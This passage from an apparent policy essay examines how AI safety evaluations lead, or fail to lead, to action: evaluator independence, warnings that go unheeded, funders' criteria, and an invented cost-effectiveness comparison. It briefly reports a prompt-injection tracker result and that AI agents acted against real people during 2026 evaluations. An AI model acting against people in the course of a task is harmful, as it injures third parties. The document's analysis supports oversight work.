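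Financial ties don't always stop an evaluator from publishing unfavorable results. Gray Swan, an evaluation company, developed 12 safety benchmarks with Nvidia, yet its public tracker rated an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. The attacks worked 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. The model was also open, so Nvidia couldn't have prevented the test by refusing access. Evaluators do need the developer to grant access to an unreleased model, which suggests that dependence on access may be a more serious problem than financial ties.

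### Warnings that nobody acts on

Leicht fears that if no disaster follows an ignored finding, people may discount the next one. There may be many such findings, since the Belfer study identified 154 significant warnings that the company had not visibly dealt with.

The inference from "nothing happened" to "there was no danger" is weaker than it feels. Suppose that 154 independent warnings led to no action and no catastrophe. If each had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them safely would be:

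0.99^154 ≈ 0.21

Even if each warning carried a risk that hardly anyone would accept, the chance of a clean record would be about one in five. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record would rule out only risks above about 1.9% per warning. It would be even weaker evidence about warnings that concern future models, because the danger hasn't had time to appear.

Few officials will do this calculation, and most people reasonably take alarms less seriously when they seem to have no result. A company could limit the damage by publishing its reasons whenever it decides not to act. A statement such as "We took no action because three older models can do the same" gives readers information about the danger that someone can check. If the company says nothing, readers can't tell whether it fixed the problem, judged it harmless or never read the report.

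Reassuring results can have a similar effect. One person who thought the adviser had overstated the case still worried about evaluators telling officials that a model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe. Even if this is correct, officials may relax and later wish that someone had pressed for earlier preparation. Evaluators can reduce this risk by saying how soon models are likely to reach the dangerous level.

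### Which remedies repair which link

Proposals to give evaluators wider access mainly address the first step, getting a valid result. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access, depending on the model and how the results will be used. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. For a model that is significantly more capable than the last, evaluators would get substantial information and a limited view of its internal workings. They would get full access and comprehensive information for a step change in ability, or when the decision to release depends on their results.

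Full access could help someone steal or misuse the model, so it needs safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend methods that are common elsewhere, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, drew on 39 experts, some from AI companies, to produce a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes placing evaluators inside the company with access to its live internal systems, much as the nuclear industry allows on-site inspection. Such access matters most for checking claims about the company's own practices, which nobody can test by sending requests to a model.

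Access alone doesn't make a test valid, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. An embedded evaluator whose test is a poor proxy for a real attack would still get unreliable results.

Independent funding also protects the validity of results. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also propose standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and call for exploring ways to pay auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the coauthors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if auditing became standard.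 Leicht's worry about evaluators who campaign for compulsory evaluations therefore applies to this paper too, although its proposed rules would make it harder for auditors to go easy on companies.

Better reporting channels help a finding reach someone who can fix the flaw, though they do not oblige a company to fix it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* identifies three obstacles to reporting: AI has little culture of reporting flaws, few schemes for receiving reports and no legal protection for independent testers. It recommends that evaluators submit flaw reports, as software researchers do, and that developers set up disclosure programmes. These programmes would also coordinate reports of flaws that affect many companies' models, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others.

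Requiring developers to respond to findings would repair the next two links, because each finding would reach a decision maker, who would then have to decide what to do about it. A law could give a developer, say, 60 days to answer any significant finding from a recognised evaluator by describing what it did or explaining why it did nothing. This would burden the developer much less than delaying a model. The developer could send sensitive details to a regulator and publish a summary. The evaluator would still have to report the finding to the right office, and urgent findings would need a shorter deadline because a response within 60 days would come too late for a launch the following week.

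A company that expects others to bear most of the harm can still refuse in writing to fix a problem and carry on, unless it faces liability or a regulator that can impose a fix. Illinois's annual audits are a partial check, because an auditor can catch a company that breaks a promise in its framework to add safeguards above a threshold, but not one that never made the promise.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a company might cite a narrow audit in court as proof that it had been careful, even though the auditor never tested whether the model could help with an attack.

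Verification addresses the last step in the theory of change by checking whether an action lowered risk. In its simplest form, the evaluator who found a weakness repeats the attack, and variations of it, on the final model before the company says it has fixed the problem. AISI needed that opportunity with GPT-5.5. Evaluators can often run these tests on a public model without permission, which would also reveal fixes the company never announced.

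Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They think current AI assessments reach at most the lowest of their four levels. They recommend that audits of the most advanced developers soon reach the second level, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which nobody can do yet.

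Even a verified fix can stop working when the company updates its model or attackers find a new method. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and want those conclusions to lapse when the conditions change. None of the 20 reports covered in *Audit Cards* specified when its results would become obsolete.

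## Judging an evaluation project against the problem it addresses

A funder has to judge an evaluation project before anyone has run it, so there are no responses to count yet. In their published criteria, most funders ask applicants a lot about how good the measurement will be and much less about who will act on the results.

### What funders ask for

Some of the most detailed criteria come from a 2025 call for proposals by Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million for work on AI capability evaluations. Developers had promised to take precautions once their models reached certain abilities, and Open Philanthropy worried that existing tests weren't good enough to show when that happened.

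A new benchmark had to meet five requirements:

- It measures an ability that matters in a plausible threat model for a global catastrophe.
- It tests AI agents, which have to work through many steps without help.
- It is valid, so that high and low scores correspond to high and low performance in the real world.
- It is hard enough to challenge world-class experts, probably with tasks that take them days or more.
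- It follows good scientific practice, which includes documenting the set-up and keeping some of the tasks private.

Open Philanthropy stressed difficulty so heavily in its call because an easy test is only informative when a model fails it, which is reassuring. Passing one doesn't show that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. It also knew that hard tests don't stay hard as models improve. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best models scored under 2% at its release and 25% by the time of the call.

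None of the five requirements mentions a user, so an applicant could meet them all without saying who would read the results or what that person would do with them. The call came closest to raising this in its list of open research questions, which included how to be confident that high scores justify meaningful action on safety. Open Philanthropy had evidently noticed the gap, but it offered to fund research on it instead of requiring every applicant to address it.

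One critic objected online that nobody could draw a decision-relevant conclusion from benchmarks like Cybench and RE-Bench, and that companies' safety frameworks were a sham. The call's author replied that companies were not the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't govern release decisions in the long term. The author claimed only that such benchmarks provide some evidence about the risk and feed into company policies and proposals for regulation, not that they tell anyone exactly what to do.

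That reply partly explains the criteria. The call says that governments, regulators and society at large need reliable measurements, and a funder can't reasonably expect a benchmark builder to name one official who represents all of them. But when a project's audience is that broad, nobody can check the project against a particular decision.

Testers have at least used some of the benchmarks that came out of Open Philanthropy's earlier call for proposals, in 2023. The British and American government institutes ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. It's less clear whether the scores affected either release.

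The same funder judged evaluations differently in its call on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* listed model evaluations among the eligible subjects and put theory of change first among its criteria. Applicants needed a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk that justified the activities they wanted funded. Research projects would often need a specific audience. Coefficient Giving also suggested imagining a project's most likely results and asking whether any would be relevant to strategy or policy, which resembles Patton's rehearsal with made-up findings. A rigorous benchmark with no obvious user might therefore have done well in the first call but badly in the second.

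Other funders mostly focus on the measurement itself. *Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers up to six months of support and access to models, and lists four criteria: relevance to important safety problems, feasibility, validity, and how easily others can reproduce and apply the method. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, went a little further in its biosecurity *RFP* (2024). It judged impact partly by whether anyone could put the results into practice, though applicants didn't have to say who would. These criteria matter because money is scarce. The fund chose a later group of projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

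British public funding offers two useful variations. CRANE's *Call for Proposals* (2026), which covers cybersecurity research in general, told applicants to explain the threat or problem they would address and to consider grounding the project in a genuine use case. Funders of AI evaluations could easily ask for the same. In 2024 AISI offered a bounty to outsiders who built new evaluations for it. Its technical staff reviewed each application, and it paid in full only for finished evaluations that met its criteria. When the organisation that will run an evaluation also commissions it, the builder knows from the start who wants it, though someone still has to act on the scores.

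### Six questions to ask about a project

A funder could combine these criteria with the theory of change by asking six questions:

1. Does the ability tested lie on the path to harm?
2. Is it an obstacle for the attacker?
3. Would the user know the answer without the test?
4. Can the user act in time?
5. Who is best placed to build the test?
6. What harm could the project itself do?

An evaluation project is worth very little if it measures the wrong ability, however careful its statistics are, or if its users already know the results or can't act on them.

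### Abilities that stand in an attacker's way

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what attackers can already do. CSIS describes it using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate. Few actors start at the bottom. A state may already have laboratories, a criminal group may have money and people, and a model adds some of the rungs they still lack.

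A test therefore has to specify the actor, their starting point and the obstacle the model removes. CSIS also asks which obstacles would remain and whether defenders could use the same ability. A model's clear explanation of uranium enrichment hardly helps an ordinary person, who has no centrifuges. A government that already has nuclear engineers and a civilian industry might benefit much more from the same model.

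Whether a benchmark measures a skill that an actor lacks depends on the actor, as a 2026 experiment in genome design shows. Researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A benchmark for this skill would measure something on the path to a biological weapon. But the work took experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. A novice would not know how to make a virus even from a perfect design, while a well-equipped laboratory might lack only the design.

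An ability can be necessary for causing harm without being hard to acquire. Suppose two teams worry about a novice trying to grow a dangerous virus. One team writes 300 multiple-choice questions about how viruses enter cells and copy themselves, and finds that a new model scores 95% where the last one scored 70%. The novice needs some of this knowledge, but standard textbooks cover it, so the better model saves perhaps an afternoon of reading.

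The other team collects notes and photographs from failed experiments with harmless viruses. It asks people without training to work out what went wrong, half of them using the model and half using only a search engine. Finding such faults takes experience that people seldom write down, so a search engine is little help. If the people with the model find twice as many faults, the model is probably weakening a barrier that used to stop novices.

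Even this test covers only one obstacle, and help with one step doesn't guarantee success at the next, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests. Before building an evaluation, a team could ask laboratory instructors where beginners usually get stuck. That would give the team a reason to test a particular step other than the ease of writing questions about it.

Open Philanthropy took much the same view in its call. It preferred hacking tests to tests of general programming, and tests of the hardest steps in an attack to either. It also wanted hacking scores tied to what particular kinds of attacker can do, and comparisons with professionals and novices where the threat model required them.

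Models can also weaken obstacles that defenders create on purpose, such as limits on who can use a biological design tool. AISI's *Blog* describes an October 2026 test of whether coding agents can re-create published tools of this kind from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool protects less than it seems to, which matters to anyone relying on such a restriction.

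### What the user already knows, and when they can act

The intended user of an evaluation may already be able to get the same information elsewhere. Several government institutes, nonprofits and companies already measure AI models' hacking ability, so another benchmark of the same kind would probably do little to change the decisions of an official who reads their reports. A funder should therefore ask what the user believes now and what other sources they have.

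The AI Safety Fund's call contained a more promising idea. It invited tests of whether a model could help hide work on a biological weapon, for example by dealing with contract laboratories on an attacker's behalf. These laboratories do experiments for paying customers and need to know who the customers are and what they want. They may have no AI specialists, so without a test they might learn that models can help attackers in this way only from an actual attempt. They could also act on the results, for instance by checking customers more carefully or having a person review unusual orders.

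Whether a project is timely depends on when it can deliver results. The biosecurity call opened in November 2024, proposals were due in January 2025, and projects could last up to a year. A team that used the whole year couldn't have reported before January 2026, 14 months after the call opened. AISI estimates that models' time horizon on hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about eightfold growth over that period. Models' biology capabilities may improve at a different pace, but a result about the models of 2024 would have been out of date by then.

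Researchers can reduce this problem by building a test that others can rerun quickly on each new model. This is easy with a set of computer tasks but very hard with a trial that needs 150 volunteers and a laboratory. A slow study still makes sense if the decision is slow too. A health authority planning a vaccine factory can wait a year for better evidence, but that would be too late for a developer with a launch next month. A late result can also be useful if the decision is repeated, because a company that reviews its safeguards every few months can use the result at its next review.

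### Who should build which test

The best builder depends on the test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, consider four arrangements. A government institute can build a test itself or with hired experts. Government institutes, companies and foundations can also pay outside groups to build one independently. Finally, an AI company can build its own.

One approach is to first work out who can build the test, which depends on expertise, money, security clearance and access to the model. The choice among them then depends on who would be quickest and who is independent enough given the size of the risk. If the quickest builder has a conflict of interest, it matters whether a public body would notice a test that doesn't work.

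Who should run a biological weapons evaluation depends on the test. Finding out whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon might require classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues would leave that test to government institutes. AISI likewise argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information.

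A study of whether a model helps novices use public information requires biologists but no secret information, and usually no special access. For these studies, they recommend that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require companies to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that only involve sending requests to a model. Funding several groups makes sense because nobody is sure which route an attacker would take, and different groups will probably try different ones. But a government has less control over the quality of tests it didn't build.

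Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so people building a misuse test for one need to be able to retrain it too. Otherwise they will be testing a weaker model than attackers can use. Thurnherr and colleagues add that a closed model's weights may leak, so it is sometimes worth testing a closed model as if it were open.

Their scheme gives less weight to how close a test's builder is to the people who use the results. A company's safeguard team can read its own test results the same afternoon, while a university group with a better test may spend months looking for someone to read its results. But the company also has the strongest interest in a reassuring result. As a compromise, outsiders could build the test, the company could run it, and the outsiders could then check the records. The outsiders would have to stay involved because interpreting a result can take detailed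 knowledge of how the test was developed.

Payment terms also affect who can take part. AISI's bounty gave people who reached the building stage £2,000 for computing and paid the rest if they succeeded. A programmer could build a set of hacking tasks on those terms, but hardly anyone could run a laboratory study.

### The harm a project can do

Publishing a test of a dangerous ability may make models better at it. Developers compete on public benchmarks, and a benchmark with automatic scoring is convenient to train on because a computer can mark thousands of attempts. A developer may train on it just to look good in a comparison, but the next model is then better at the dangerous task, and the benchmark has added to the risk it was meant to expose.

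Open Philanthropy invited proposals on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into targets. It also required benchmark builders to keep a representative set of tasks private and compare scores on the public and private sets. This comparison exposes a model that has memorised the public answers. It doesn't help much if training on the public tasks has taught the model the skill itself, because the model will then do well on both sets.

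Some features that funders like make this problem worse. Open Philanthropy favoured benchmarks that gave fine-grained scores, offered feedback along the way and worked with widely used software. These features help evaluators, but they also make a benchmark easier to train on. The AI Safety Fund preferred open release but accepted limits where open access would be harmful. For the most dangerous skills, it is probably best to keep every task private and publish only the results, even though outside researchers then can't reproduce them.

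Running a test can also hurt people who have nothing to do with it. In several evaluations in 2026, including the one described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents acted against real people or organisations. The budget for a test of capable agents therefore has to include containment and someone to watch the runs.

Realism can conflict with consent as well. The most realistic way to find out whether a model could fool a contract laboratory is to let it try, but the AI Safety Fund's rules forbade misleading such laboratories without their informed consent. Researchers could ask a laboratory's managers for permission without telling the staff who handle orders. The managers might warn their staff, but the test would still show more than a questionnaire would.

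A less visible effect of an evaluation project is that it takes people's time away from other projects. A virologist who spends three months writing quiz questions, for example, has less time to design a better test. Coefficient Giving counts the time a project takes from evaluators and collaborators when it judges cost-effectiveness. That time matters a good deal in biosecurity, where Thurnherr and colleagues say that few people are currently proficient at developing evaluations.

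### Comparing three invented projects

Suppose a funder is choosing between three projects, all meant to reduce harm from AI-assisted biological attacks. The first is a public quiz benchmark meant to persuade lawmakers to pass a strong safety law. The second is a private test of one developer's safeguards, and the developer's engineers would fix any weakness it found. The third is a laboratory trial with novices, which a health authority would use to decide whether to tighten the rules for ordering DNA.

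A simple way to compare them is to multiply the chances along the theory of change by the size of the benefit at the end:

Expected harm averted = P(valid) × P(used if valid) × P(acted on if used) × share of harm the action averts

All the figures in this example are invented. The law would avert the most harm, 20%, because it would bind every developer. The repaired safeguard would avert 2% because it covers only one company's models, and the DNA rules would avert 10%. The trial costs five times as much as either of the other projects.

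| Project | Valid | Used | Acted on | Harm averted by the action | Expected harm averted | Cost | Per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz benchmark for lawmakers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.3% | 1 | 0.3% |
| Private safeguard test | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2% | 1.1% | 1 | 1.1% |
| Laboratory trial | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10% | 1.3% | 5 | 0.25% |

Ignoring cost, the laboratory trial ranks first, slightly ahead of the safeguard test and far ahead of the quiz. Per unit of cost, the safeguard test ranks first by a wide margin and the trial ranks last. The quiz has the largest potential benefit but only a 1.5% chance of achieving it. That estimate may be too high, given how rarely the Belfer study found binding government action.

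The figures look much more exact than they are, because multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If the true value of each of the quiz's four inputs could be anywhere from half to double the guess, the expected benefit could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 4.8%. The estimates for both other projects fall well within that range. The order of the quiz and the trial isn't meaningful, because the trial would rank above the quiz if it cost 4 units instead of 5.

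The formula also assumes that an invalid result does no harm. But lawmakers might, for example, take false reassurance from an invalid quiz result and drop a useful bill. The quiz is as likely to be invalid as valid. If lawmakers are also as likely to act on an invalid result, and doing so adds as much harm as a valid one would have averted, the quiz's expected benefit falls from 0.3% to zero. On the same assumptions, the safeguard test still averts about 1.0% and the trial 0.7%.

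The table also leaves out what would happen without the project. If the developer's own red-teamers would have found half the weaknesses anyway, the safeguard test is worth 0.57%, half the figure in the table. It still ranks first per unit of cost, but the funder should ask the developer about this before paying. The share of harm averted is even less certain. If attackers can switch to another company's unprotected model, that share might be 0.5% rather than 2%, and the safeguard test would then score about the same as the quiz.

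Dividing by cost can also mislead a funder because the funder can't buy the same project over and over. With 6 units to spend, the safeguard test and the laboratory trial together would avert about 2.4%. The safeguard test and the quiz, which have the two best scores per unit of cost, would avert 1.4% and leave 4 units unspent. If the funder spent those on more tests of the same filter, each test would probably find fewer new weaknesses than the last. The table also leaves out harms, such as models being trained on published questions, unless the funder subtracts them.

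The exercise is still useful for finding a project's weakest step. Perfect questions would only double the quiz's expected benefit, but a legislator who had agreed to use the results in a bill might raise the chance of action from 10% to 50%, which would increase the expected benefit fivefold.
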